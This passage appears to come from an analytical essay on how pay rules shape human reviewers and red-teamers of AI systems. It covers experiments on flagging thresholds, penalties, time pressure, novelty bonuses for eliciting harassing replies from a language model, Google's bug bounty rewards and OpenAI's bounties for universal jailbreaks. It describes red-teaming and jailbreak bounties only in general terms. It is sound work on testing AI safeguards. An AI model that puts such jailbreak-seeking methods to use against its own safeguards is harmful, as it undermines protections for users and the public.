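Employers can also change the threshold by accident. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task much closer to safety review. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States, mostly experienced online workers, to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that each figure came from an AI and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures so that the errors would resemble those language models had made in earlier work.

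Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some people who flagged a figure only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to type in the correct one. Half were offered a bonus. Each person's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI lasted, and they did not. The results come from the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

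People who had to type in the right value flagged significantly fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = .028), although the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. A study that recorded only accuracy would have found little or no effect, even though people had changed what they flagged.

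The formula for β predicts this pattern. Having to type in a value with every flag, right or wrong, makes false alarms more costly and catches less rewarding, and both changes raise the best threshold. In the example where a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, suppose that typing in each value costs as much as one false alarm. The cost ratio goes from 1/9 to 2/8, and β rises from 1 to 2.25. The reviewer should then catch 72 flaws instead of 84 and raise 72 false alarms instead of 143.

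The typing requirement may also have changed how people searched the table, so we can't attribute the whole effect to a higher threshold. Someone who has to supply the right figure must look for it in the table, and may find that the AI's figure was correct. This better checking would prevent some false alarms and could explain the small rise in accuracy. People who couldn't find a better figure may also have given up and accepted the AI's.

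To avoid the problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones that the first group flags. This seems sensible for safety review too. If reviewers can pass an item with a single click but must give a written justification, a severity score and a suggested fix to flag it, the extra work discourages flagging, as a fine would. The employer might collect useful details about the flaws that reviewers report, but hear about fewer flaws.

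Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in basic pay, to the most accurate 10% of participants. People who knew about the bonus flagged only negligibly more figures, and neither accuracy nor any other measure changed significantly in the regression. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best on a difficult task, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. An average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence from it.

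Another reason not to expect more flags is that this prize, like the bonus in the study by Jain and colleagues, rewarded accuracy. It gave people a reason to be more careful but no reason to become more suspicious. The small prize did little, but we can't tell from this result what a penalty for misses would have done.

The types of error participants missed support the idea that the task itself limited some people. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule, which took some understanding to notice. If a reviewer doesn't understand a rule, figures that break it look no more suspicious than sound ones, so the two bell curves coincide. A penalty could still make that reviewer catch more of these errors, but only if they also flagged a similar share of sound figures.

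People's attitudes to AI made more difference than the bonus did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. The sceptics flagged more figures, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics might explain the gap. But reviewers may start with quite different thresholds, and the same penalty could make one usefully cautious and lead another to flag nearly everything.

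### When a lower threshold is worth its cost

An evaluator should want a lower threshold for flagging when a missed flaw would do much more harm than an unnecessary second look. This is often true in safety work, provided that somebody checks the flags before acting on them. But second looks take effort, and the total effort rises steeply as the threshold falls.

If a specialist takes ten minutes to check each flag in the example of 1,000 items, the reviewer's threshold determines how much checking the specialist has to do. When the penalties for a miss and a false alarm are equal, the reviewer raises 62 flags, which take about 10 hours to check. When the penalty for a miss is nine times as large, the reviewer raises 227 flags, which take about 38 hours. The additional 28 hours uncover 38 more flaws, or one for about every 43 minutes of the specialist's time. Raising the penalty from 9 to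 27 times as large uncovers only 10 more flaws, at nearly three hours each. That time is well spent if the flaw is an answer that would help someone make a nerve agent, but not if it's a wrong date in a film review.

The specialist also makes mistakes. With the ninefold penalty, only 37% of the flags are real, and someone who has just dismissed six false alarms in a row may not check the seventh flag carefully. If the specialist wrongly dismisses one real flaw in ten, the two together catch about 76 flaws instead of 84.

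Lower thresholds cause a different problem when an evaluator uses the flags to estimate how often a model fails. In the example, 10% of the outputs are flawed. The reviewer flags 6% of all outputs when the penalties for the two errors are equal, and 23% when the penalty for a miss is nine times as large. If a company had one model reviewed under the first rule and an equally safe model under the second, the second model would appear to fail almost four times as often. The evaluator would need to confirm the flags and estimate how many flaws the reviewers had missed before comparing the two models.

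An evaluator who wants a lower threshold should still penalise false alarms. If a second check costs the organisation $10 and a typical missed flaw costs it $90, making the penalty for a miss nine times the penalty for a false alarm gives reviewers a reason to flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being flawed. The evaluator could also tell reviewers to use that rule. An instruction costs less than a penalty scheme, but reviewers may find it hard to tell a 10% chance from a 3% one, and the evaluator would need to measure their catches and false alarms to learn what threshold they were actually using.

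## How pressure, penalties and complex pay rules can make the same task harder

A penalty for misses can move a reviewer's flagging threshold without changing how well they tell flawed items from sound ones. It can also make them worse at telling the two apart. A reviewer who could lose a day's pay over one missed flaw may spend part of every minute thinking about the money, and so find fewer flaws in the same 14 minutes of checking. The task is then harder, because the chance of a catch, P(e, s), is lower at the same effort and skill.

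This could happen in at least four ways, and each should leave different traces in the time people take and the errors they make.

| What goes wrong | Time per item | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the consequences of an error | The same or longer | More misses and more false alarms, mostly on items that take concentration |
| The reviewer rushes | Shorter, sometimes well inside the time allowed | More of both, mostly where a flaw takes several steps to find |
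| The reviewer leans on whatever advice is at hand | The same or shorter | Fewer where the advice is right, more where it's wrong |
| The pay rule itself takes thought | Longer, or fewer items finished | More of both at first, fading as the rule becomes familiar |

Pressure can make people work longer and catch less. In the earlier model, a reviewer with a $30 reward for a certain catch works for 14 minutes and catches 53%. If raising the reward to $90 also makes the reviewer nervous enough to lower their ceiling from 70% to 55%, they work for about 23 minutes but catch only 49%. An employer would think the bonus had worked if they recorded only the time, and might think the reviewer had stopped trying if they recorded only the catches.

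### Very large bonuses

The best-known evidence that high pay can hurt performance comes from the economics experiments in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009). People at MIT, at the University of Chicago and in rural India worked on different tasks for payments that depended on their performance. The payments ranged from small to very large compared with what they usually earned. Ariely and colleagues found that very high rewards reduced performance, "with some important exceptions".

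People did worst when they had the most to gain from doing well, so they probably weren't choosing to try less. But the exceptions mean that a large bonus doesn't always backfire.

The Nairobi experiment is a useful comparison, and Uri Gneezy worked on both studies. The economist Thaler noted in 1986 that economists often dismiss mistakes in experiments by saying that people would get it right if the stakes were large enough. Enke and colleagues examined this claim. Their students did about as well with the very large bonus as with the small one, and still made mistakes.

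The difference may be partly because many of the Nairobi students didn't know how to approach the problems, so their performance had less room to fall under pressure. They could also respond to the pressure by slowing down, which a reviewer with a queue to clear may not be able to do.

Few employers would make a month's pay depend on a couple of answers, but a reviewer who could be fired or sued over one missed flaw faces similar stakes, even if the advertised bonus is small.

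### Losing money over fake hotel reviews

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested much smaller sums on a task that looks more like safety review. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. They answered alone, saw an AI's verdict, then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, but didn't tell the workers how accurate it was.

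In the first experiment, 40 workers received fixed pay, and 45 others learned that errors would reduce a bonus. Each error took $0.80 off a possible $2 on half of their 16 reviews, and $0.10 off a possible $1 on the other half.

Haduong and Smith looked at whether workers switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right, and whether they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Compared with fixed pay, the 80-cent penalty made workers better at taking good advice (p = .008) and left them about equally good at resisting wrong advice (p = .995). The 10-cent penalty didn't significantly help them take good advice, and it made them worse at resisting wrong advice (p = .013). Haduong and Smith concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high.

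The evidence for this is weak. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, which is no better than guessing. The statistically significant effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference that small could hardly be significant with 85 people, so the tests presumably treated each worker's 16 answers as if they had come from 16 people. In a regression with one observation per worker, the effect of penalties on taking good advice was marginal at best. The researchers also rejected about 75% of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks and AI-written survey answers, so the remaining workers may not be typical.

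The 80-cent penalty also raised the stakes less than it appeared to. Under it, three errors in eight reviews wiped out the $2 bonus, and a worker who was right 48% of the time had only about a one-in-eight chance of making fewer than three. Raising accuracy from 48% to 55% would have added about 7 cents to the expected bonus with the 80-cent penalty and about 6 cents with the 10-cent penalty. Workers got no feedback, so they may not have realised this, and the warning about losing 80 cents could have affected them anyway.

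In a second experiment, 76 workers also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. The improvement in taking good advice was no longer significant (p = .553), and workers who faced the 10-cent penalty were again worse than fixed-pay workers at resisting wrong advice (p = .009). When Haduong and Smith pooled the two experiments, the only significant effect of pay in the regressions was that workers who faced penalties were worse at resisting wrong advice.

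In 2025 the pair rewrote the paper around a new experiment with 302 workers from Prolific. Haduong's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (2025), describes the experiment and analyses the results. Each worker judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three pay rules. The basic rule paid $0.50 for a right answer. The second also deducted $0.80 for each wrong answer, and the third paid the $0.50 only if the right answer came within 30 seconds.

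About a third of the workers saw only the AI's verdict, a third also saw highlighted words, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever verdict the AI gave, right or wrong.

The time pressure was mostly harmful. In the regressions, it reduced workers' resistance to wrong advice by about 15% and their final accuracy by about 3%, both relative to their starting levels. It had no clear effect on whether they took good advice. The regressions used a single coefficient for pressure, so they can't separate the effect of the threatened loss from that of the time limit.

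Direct comparisons between the pay rules found significant differences only among workers who saw ChatGPT's explanations. In that group, the threatened loss made people worse at resisting wrong advice (p = .016 after correction for multiple tests). The time limit made them worse at resisting wrong advice (p = .009) and at taking good advice (p = .028). Among workers who saw highlighted words, the threatened loss seemed to help people take good advice, but the effect was not significant.

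| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 161 on Mechanical Turk, in two experiments | 302 on Prolific |
| Reviews | 16 each, 250–600 words long | 24 each, 45–120 words long |
| Design | Each worker had either fixed pay or penalties | Each worker had all three pay rules |
| Pay without added pressure | Fixed | $0.50 for each right answer |
| Added pressure | $0.80 or $0.10 off a bonus for each error | $0.80 loss for each error, or a 30-second limit |
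| Taking good advice | Better with the larger penalty, but only in the first experiment | No clear effect in the regression |
| Resisting wrong advice | Worse with penalties in the pooled regression | Worse in the regression |
| Final accuracy | No significant change | Slightly lower in the regression |

The workers' times fit the idea that the two kinds of pressure work differently. With $0.80 to lose, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the AI's advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. With a 30-second limit, they averaged only 20 seconds a review. Haduong attributes the drop in performance to rushing and compares it to choking, when people do worse in a critical moment, often because of anxiety. One worker said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

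The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. An appendix to the dissertation gives final accuracy as 55% under the basic rule, 55% with the threatened loss and 52% with the time limit. But some of these figures must be wrong, because the appendix lists the same ones for all three explanation groups, while in the main text the group with ChatGPT's explanations was significantly more accurate than the others.

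The threatened loss may have discouraged workers as well as worrying them. Someone who gains $0.50 for a right answer and loses $0.80 for a wrong one has to be right 62% of the time to break even. At 55%, a worker would expect to lose about 9 cents on every review. (The researchers topped up the pay of anyone who fell below the promised hourly wage.)

An employer who wanted to spare the workers most unsettled by penalties would find little in the experiment to help identify them. One questionnaire classed 65% of the workers as risk-loving, while another classed 70% as risk-averse. Neither score reliably predicted accuracy or resistance to wrong advice.

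The results of the two versions conflict less than their conclusions do, since the pooled regression in the 2024 version had already linked penalties to worse resistance to wrong advice. The 2024 version also compared penalties with fixed pay, while the 2025 version compared added pressure with a rule that already rewarded right answers. Introducing an incentive could make people more careful even if adding to an existing one mainly makes them anxious. Similarly, Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing performance pay usually mattered more than increasing it. The reviews in the 2025 version were also much shorter, and the workers came from a different platform, so the reversal could have several causes.

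Neither version provides much evidence about skilled reviewers. People can barely tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones, so neither pressure nor greater care could change the workers' accuracy much. A security engineer who checks code for known kinds of flaw could lose more accuracy when distracted, but is also better able to recognise when an AI's advice is wrong.

### A bonus for overriding the AI

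The pay rules in the hotel-review experiments were unpleasant but simple to follow. *When Thinking Pays Off* describes a test of a more complicated rule, in which 180 people had five minutes to sort 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI's guess and its confidence level, and could either accept the guess or classify the image themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three pay rules, each with a maximum bonus of £1.80:

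- Under the baseline rule, every right answer earned 6p.
- Under the static rule, a right answer earned 3p, plus another 3p if the person had classified the image themselves.
- Under the dynamic rule, a right answer earned 3p, plus another 6p if the person had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Half of the images qualified.

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's guesses, 13% under the static rule and 20% under the dynamic rule, compared with 51% under the baseline rule. Overall accuracy changed little, at 64.3% under the baseline rule, 63.2% under the static rule and 65.3% under the dynamic rule. The dynamic rule helped most on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% under the baseline rule.

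The fall in acceptance is too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy might be. The researchers report p < .001 for the one-point gain from the dynamic rule, but that gain is only about 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, it would not be significant in an ordinary test, and neither would even the seven-point gain on the images that favour people. The researchers weighted some participants more heavily than others and apparently counted the weights as extra observations when they calculated significance. The weighting also makes the exact acceptance rates doubtful. Under the static rule, people accepted between 15% and 30% of guesses on each of the three kinds of image in the test, yet the overall figure is 13%.

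Some of the apparent independence was also fake. Under the static rule, people often chose to classify an image themselves and then gave the same answer as the AI. The rate was 45%, compared with 32% under the dynamic rule and 17% under the baseline rule. Some of these matches must reflect genuine agreement, since a person and an AI that are both right will give the same answer. But several participants said they chose to classify images themselves just to collect the bonus. A safety reviewer with a bonus for independent verdicts could similarly copy the AI's verdict and submit it as their own.

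The dynamic rule left less room for this, but it made the work more demanding. People working under it rated their mental load about 0.4 points higher than the baseline group, whose average was about 4.2 (p = .027). They finished an average of 23.6 images, compared with 25.4 under the baseline rule and 26.9 under the static rule. The difference from the static group was significant (p = .038), but the difference from the baseline group was not.

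Multiplying the images finished by the accuracy gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person under the dynamic rule, 16.3 under the baseline rule and 17.0 under the static rule. The most accurate group produced the fewest right answers. An employer would need to know what happens to the items that reviewers don't reach. If those items wait for the next day, the slower pace costs money. If they reach users unreviewed, reviewers could catch fewer harmful items overall, despite their better accuracy.

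It isn't clear that following the dynamic rule was what tired people, because the rule also led them to classify more images themselves, which is harder than accepting the AI's guess. People under the static rule classified even more images themselves and reported almost no extra load, which suggests that a bonus that came and went added to the load. But people under the static rule also copied more of the AI's answers, so they may have done less real classifying. The screen showed any bonus beside each image, so people didn't have to remember which images qualified. A red-teamer whose pay depends on how harmful and how new each attack is would have more to work out.

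### Harder work or a choice to do less

All of these results have a rival explanation, which is that the task was no harder and people simply chose to put in less effort or to defer to the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* includes a model of how a sensible person would make that choice. They accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, and P_H is the person's chance of being right if they work out the answer themselves. The effort of working it out reduces their payoff by λ, a right answer adds γ, and a wrong one subtracts β.

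Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, a wrong one carries no penalty, and a person values the effort of working out the answer at 5 cents. Even without anxiety or confusion, someone who weighs pay against effort will over-rely on the AI, accepting its answer even when they would be up to 10 percentage points more accurate on their own.

If each wrong answer also costs 80 cents, the margin shrinks to less than 4 points, so the model predicts that people threatened with a loss will work out more answers for themselves. Workers in the 2025 hotel-review experiment did spend longer, but those who saw ChatGPT's explanations became worse at resisting wrong advice.

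Workers could be doing that because they mistakenly believe the AI is more accurate than they are. Workers who believe this will sensibly follow the AI more closely when more money is at stake, so they should take more of its good advice as well as more of its bad advice. The first hotel-review experiment partly fits this pattern, because workers who faced penalties changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for workers with fixed pay.

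Greater deference alone doesn't explain the effect of the time limit in the 2025 version. The limit made workers who saw ChatGPT's explanations less likely to take good advice and less likely to resist bad advice, whereas people who just deferred more would have taken more of the good advice. These workers had become worse at telling good advice from bad, which resembles a fall in d′ more than a shift in a threshold. But they also spent about a third less time on each review, so reduced effort could explain the result even if the task was no harder.

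The threatened loss is better evidence that pressure can make a task harder, because workers took longer and those with ChatGPT's explanations still resisted wrong advice less. But the significant result comes from only one of the three explanation groups, and that group's ability to take good advice didn't clearly fall. Workers may also have spent the extra time worrying about the 80 cents rather than reading the reviews more closely, and neither version of the experiment controlled or measured how they used that time.

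## What red-teamers look for when the pay rule changes

Because red-teamers choose where to look, a new pay rule can change what they find even if they work as hard as before. Suppose a developer pays $20 for every failure of its chatbot. A red-teamer can produce another example of a familiar failure in half an hour, but needs three hours to find a new kind. The red-teamer therefore earns $40 an hour from familiar failures and less than $7 an hour from new kinds. After a six-hour day, the developer will probably have twelve versions of one problem, even if it would have preferred two new ones. It would have to pay $120 for each new kind of failure to match the hourly rate for familiar ones.

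Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the economic theory of jobs like this. When a job has several parts, performance pay both motivates hard work and affects how workers divide their attention among the parts. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

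In the main version of their model, the burden of effort on the worker depends only on the total, however it's divided among tasks. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can be best even when one part of the job is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to pay. The harder the other parts are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the easily measured part.

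The harm in a single reply is fairly easy to score. It's harder to measure how well a group of red-teamers has covered the possible failures, because that depends on what everyone in the group has found. An organiser could pay a fixed wage and ask people to look for different failures, or could try to measure coverage and pay for that too.

### Paying for harm and novelty together

The two experiments in which people tried to get harassing replies from a small language model tested a bonus for coverage. Johannes Walter, Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet ran them with 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July 2025. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and main analyses in advance. Walter gives the full account in his dissertation.

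Every reply received a novelty score as well as a harassment score. Software converted each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then compared this list with the lists for all earlier replies that anyone in the same experimental group had obtained in other chats. The distance to the closest match gave a score from 0 (nearly identical) to 1 (as different as possible). If all the earlier replies were about politics, a reply about sport would score highly.

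The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. The harassment-only group saw the harassment score and earned a bonus in proportion to it. The novelty group saw both the harassment and novelty scores and earned a bonus in proportion to their product. Because the scores were multiplied, a harmless reply earned nothing even if it was original, and a harassing reply earned little if it copied an earlier one.

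Multiplying the bonus by a novelty score below 1 reduces it, so the novelty group might do worse simply because it had less to gain. The researchers therefore ran the experiment twice, keeping the harassment-only group's rule the same. In April, the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn no more than the harassment-only group for an equally harassing reply. In July, they added 1 to the novelty score before multiplying, so the novelty group earned at least as much. If the novelty group did worse both times, low pay would be a poor explanation.

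Adding 1 also changed how much novelty mattered, however. Take one reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.3, and another with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. These are the bonuses they would earn, as multiples of the basic bonus amount:

| Pay rule | More harassing reply (0.8, 0.3) | More novel reply (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Novelty rule in April | 0.24 | 0.24 |
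| Novelty rule in July | 1.04 | 0.64 |

In April, the two replies paid someone in the novelty group the same amount, but in July the more harassing one paid over 60% more. The July rule therefore paid better and gave people less reason to accept a less harassing reply for the sake of novelty.

The novelty group got a lower average product of the two scores in both experiments, although the researchers had predicted a higher one. The table shows averages for the reply with the highest product in each chat, using the 0-to-1 novelty scale for both experiments. It also includes some measures of what people did.

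| | April, harassment only | April, novelty | July, harassment only | July, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Messages per chat | 9.29 | 8.47 | 9.72 | 9.54 |
| Words per chat | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |
| Different tactics per chat | 3.15 | 2.81 | 3.23 | 2.99 |

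The novelty group's replies were 28% less harassing in April and 22% less in July, and no more novel. Walter calls this a "backfiring effect".

The evidence for the fall in harassment is fairly good (p = .005 in April and .016 in July). The main outcome was the product of the two scores, for which the two-sided p-values are .050 and .074. Walter describes both results as statistically significant, but the July result misses the usual .05 threshold. He also reports smaller one-sided values, .025 and .037, but these come from tests for an effect opposite to the one he had predicted. Still, two experiments with similar results are better evidence than either alone. Combining the two-sided p-values by a standard method gives about .008.

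The July result is also less stable. Novelty scores tend to fall as the pool of earlier replies grows, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the last 15% of replies, when the pool was large and changing slowly. The April gap was wider among these replies, with averages of 0.112 for the harassment-only group and 0.041 for the novelty group. In July the averages were 0.106 and 0.084, a difference that could easily be chance.

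The experiments also provide weaker evidence about whole crowds than about individuals. A person's novelty score depends on what others in the group have found, so each group is in effect a single crowd. Together, the two experiments compared two crowds under a novelty rule with two under the harassment-only rule. A statistical test on hundreds of individuals can't show how much two crowds would differ under the same rule.

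### Less effort, a harder task or effort in the wrong place

Walter thinks the novelty group was worse at getting harassing replies because it had the harder task of pursuing two goals at once, which divided people's attention. He argues that reduced effort can't be the main cause, because the gap persisted in July, when the novelty group had more to gain and sent about as many messages as the harassment-only group.

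The July results are good evidence against the idea that people gave up because of low pay. Judging by the average scores, the novelty group earned less than a third as much in bonuses as the harassment-only group in April, but around 10% more in July. Harassment still fell by almost as much in July as in April. The July rule also made each additional point of harassment worth about 36% more to the novelty group than to the harassment-only group, so the novelty group had a stronger financial reason to keep trying for harassing replies.

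The message counts are weaker evidence. In July, the novelty group sent an average of 0.18 fewer messages per chat, with a 95% interval that runs from about 0.9 fewer to 0.5 more. It therefore includes a drop as large as the one in April. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the test counted each person's three chats as if they came from three people. (The April difference is less certain than its p-value of .023 suggests for the same reason.)

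Even if the 9% drop in messages in April was real, it would account for only about a third of the fall in harassment, assuming harassment rises in proportion to the number of messages. People could also put less thought into each message without sending fewer. The July novelty group wrote more words than the harassment-only group, which suggests they hadn't lost interest. But in both experiments, the novelty groups tried fewer different tactics per chat. An AI model identified the tactics, so those counts are approximate.

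Worse choices of tactic can't explain most of the gap. The two groups used a broadly similar mix of tactics, and for nearly every tactic in April, the novelty group got replies that were less harassing. With one of the most common tactics, the average harassment score was 0.35 in the harassment-only group and 0.23 in the novelty group. Walter concludes that people carried out the same tactics less well because they were also thinking about novelty, but the result would be the same if they were simply trying less hard.

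Another possibility follows directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. People in the novelty group may have worked just as hard in total, but put some of that effort into being original and so less into getting harassing replies. Those replies would then be no harder to get for a given amount of effort aimed at them.

If so, the effort they spent on novelty achieved almost nothing. Their messages were only 0.3% more varied in April and 0.2% more varied in July on the researchers' measure of spread, and the model's replies were no more novel. One reason may be that red-teamers could see from the novelty score how similar a reply was to earlier ones, but not which areas nobody had tried. Walter suggests giving red-teamers a map of what the group has already found.

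The rule produced less of what it was meant to reward whether people were distracted or putting effort into the wrong thing, so the difference may matter to the organiser mainly when choosing a remedy. Practice could help people who find the scoring confusing, whereas people who are wasting effort searching for novelty need better information about where to look.

The experiments also can't separate the pay from what people saw. Only the novelty group saw a novelty score beside each reply, and its instructions were more complicated. A second number on the screen might distract people even if it didn't affect their pay. To test this, the researchers would need a third group that saw the novelty score but earned bonuses for harassment alone. (Separating effort from difficulty more generally takes other changes to the design too.)

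### Novelty among the harmful replies

Novelty pay looks more effective once Walter removes replies that weren't very harassing. Among April replies with a harassment score of at least 0.25, average novelty was 0.415 in the novelty group and 0.390 in the harassment-only group. In July, the averages were 0.400 and 0.391. The novelty group scored significantly higher on novelty in seven of the eight combinations of experiment and cut-off he tried. He concludes that novelty pay does increase variety once an organiser sets a minimum level of harm, and recommends setting that minimum before paying for novelty.

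The recommendation is sensible, but this analysis doesn't show that it works. The pay rule affected which replies passed a harassment cut-off, so random assignment doesn't make those replies comparable, even though it made the two groups comparable at the start.

Suppose skilled red-teamers get replies with an average novelty of 0.42, and less skilled ones average 0.36. In the harassment-only group, each kind gets 50 replies that pass the cut-off, so the overall average is 0.39. The novelty rule then confuses the less skilled people, and only 20 of their replies pass. The average rises to about 0.40, even though nobody has found anything more novel and the group has found 30 fewer harmful replies. These numbers are invented, but the difference in averages is about as large as the one in July.

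The analysis also pooled individual replies, so someone who sent many successful messages counted many times. A better measure would be the number of distinct, sufficiently harmful replies each person found, with a zero for anyone who found none. That would also be closer to what a developer wants to know.

An early draft of *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reported that the April novelty rule was also more efficient, producing more novelty-weighted harassment per euro. The later dissertation attributes this apparent benefit to the pay formula. The April novelty group achieved 78% of the harassment-only group's average product score and received less than a third of the bonus money, but the organiser might have saved as much by offering the harassment-only group a smaller bonus. In July, when the novelty rule paid more, it was less efficient.

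### Skill, luck and who to recruit

In both experiments, people who earned above the median bonus produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. The novelty rule didn't help them either. Walter argues that choosing skilled red-teamers matters more than designing incentives for unskilled ones.

This may well be true, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. If everyone were equally skilled and each chat had a one-in-five chance of success, 51% of people would have no success after three chats. The rest would have produced all the successes, but an organiser who rehired them would find that they did no better than anyone else the next time.

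An organiser can check whether the people who do well in one session also do well in the next. If they do, it makes sense to use the first session as a recruitment test. If they don't, the organiser should pay for more attempts instead.

Training red-teamers might also help. The most common tactics were blunt, and their average harassment scores were usually between 0.19 and 0.35. The most effective tactic in April, which fewer people used, averaged more than 0.5. People didn't choose tactics at random, so those who used the better ones may have been more skilled in other ways. But the gap between tactics is much larger than the gap between pay rules, and a short lesson would be easy to test.

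Both experiments recruited people first and assigned a pay rule afterwards. This is the right way to measure how a rule affects the same kind of person, but it doesn't measure whether higher pay attracts different people, which is one of the main reasons to offer it.

### What happened when Google raised its bounties

Software companies have for years run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. These programmes resemble red-teaming in that participants decide what to attack, nobody knows how many flaws exist, and weeks of work may produce nothing. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied what happened when Google raised the rewards in its main programme in July 2024.

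Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It didn't change the rewards for the least sensitive products. Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct security flaws that 487 outsiders reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws per month | About 37 | About 50 |
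| Tier 0 flaws per month | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Flaws per month from exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Average payment for a Tier 0 flaw | $7,417 | $16,626 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment would raise the total number of flaws reported by only about 20%. If Google had been buying 100 flaws at $1,000 each, it would then buy 120 at $2,000 each. Its spending would rise from $100,000 to $240,000, so each of the 20 extra flaws would cost $7,000.

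The higher rewards were more effective where Google had raised them most. The Tier 0 figures work out to about 6 flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole rise, each additional Tier 0 flaw cost about $17,600, which is probably cheap for a flaw in one of Google's most sensitive products.

People who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws overall than before, though the drop was no larger than expected from the usual turnover. But they found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more of the exceptionally good reports. Wang and colleagues infer that higher rewards led veterans to shift their effort to more valuable targets. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, but here the employer wanted the shift, because it had raised rewards most for the flaws it cared about most.

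Newcomers also contributed to the rise. The number of first-time reporters each month didn't increase noticeably, but a small group of unusually productive people joined, who found more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people, drawn experts away from other companies' programmes, or persuaded the same sort of newcomers to work longer hours. The data can't separate these explanations, because Google doesn't know how many hours people worked or what they did elsewhere.

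An employer that looks only at average output could easily mistake better recruits for harder work. Suppose 100 people find one flaw each. After a pay rise, they carry on as before, but five experts join and find six each. The average rises from 1.0 to 1.24 flaws per person. To separate the two effects, the employer has to follow the same people over time and count newcomers separately, as Wang and colleagues did. Even then, a veteran's output may rise because of practice or new tools rather than higher pay.

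This was not a randomized experiment, and some results are fragile. In October 2024, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products with similar rewards. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, which had been about 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared. Publicity for the new programme may have caused that increase, but a large grant had also drawn leading researchers away from the remaining programme in December. The rise in Tier 0 flaws and exceptionally good reports remained after the exclusion, so it is the more reliable finding.

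Google's staff also decided which flaws counted as Tier 0, and the company reorganised the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards. If reviewers put some flaws in Tier 0 that they would have placed lower before, part of the increase in Tier 0 reports would just be relabelling. Wang and colleagues also had no data on how many flaws existed, so they couldn't rule out that new, buggier software had made flaws easier to find.

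No type of flaw increased significantly in two other Google programmes whose published rewards hadn't changed, which makes a general surge in bug hunting less likely. But the average payment in those programmes still rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of flaws changed. Average payments are therefore a noisy measure of incentives, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of how strongly people respond to incentives are rough.

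### What AI companies pay outsiders to find

AI companies have started to offer similar bounties for failures of their models. In its bounties on dangerous biology, OpenAI pays the most for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on every question in a set. The terms have changed several times since the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) came next, and OpenAI announced the latest changes in July in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

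| | August 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| What one prompt must do | Clear ten questions | Clear five questions | Defeat a set biosafety challenge |
| Top prize | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Applications | Open for three weeks | Open for two months | Ongoing private programme |

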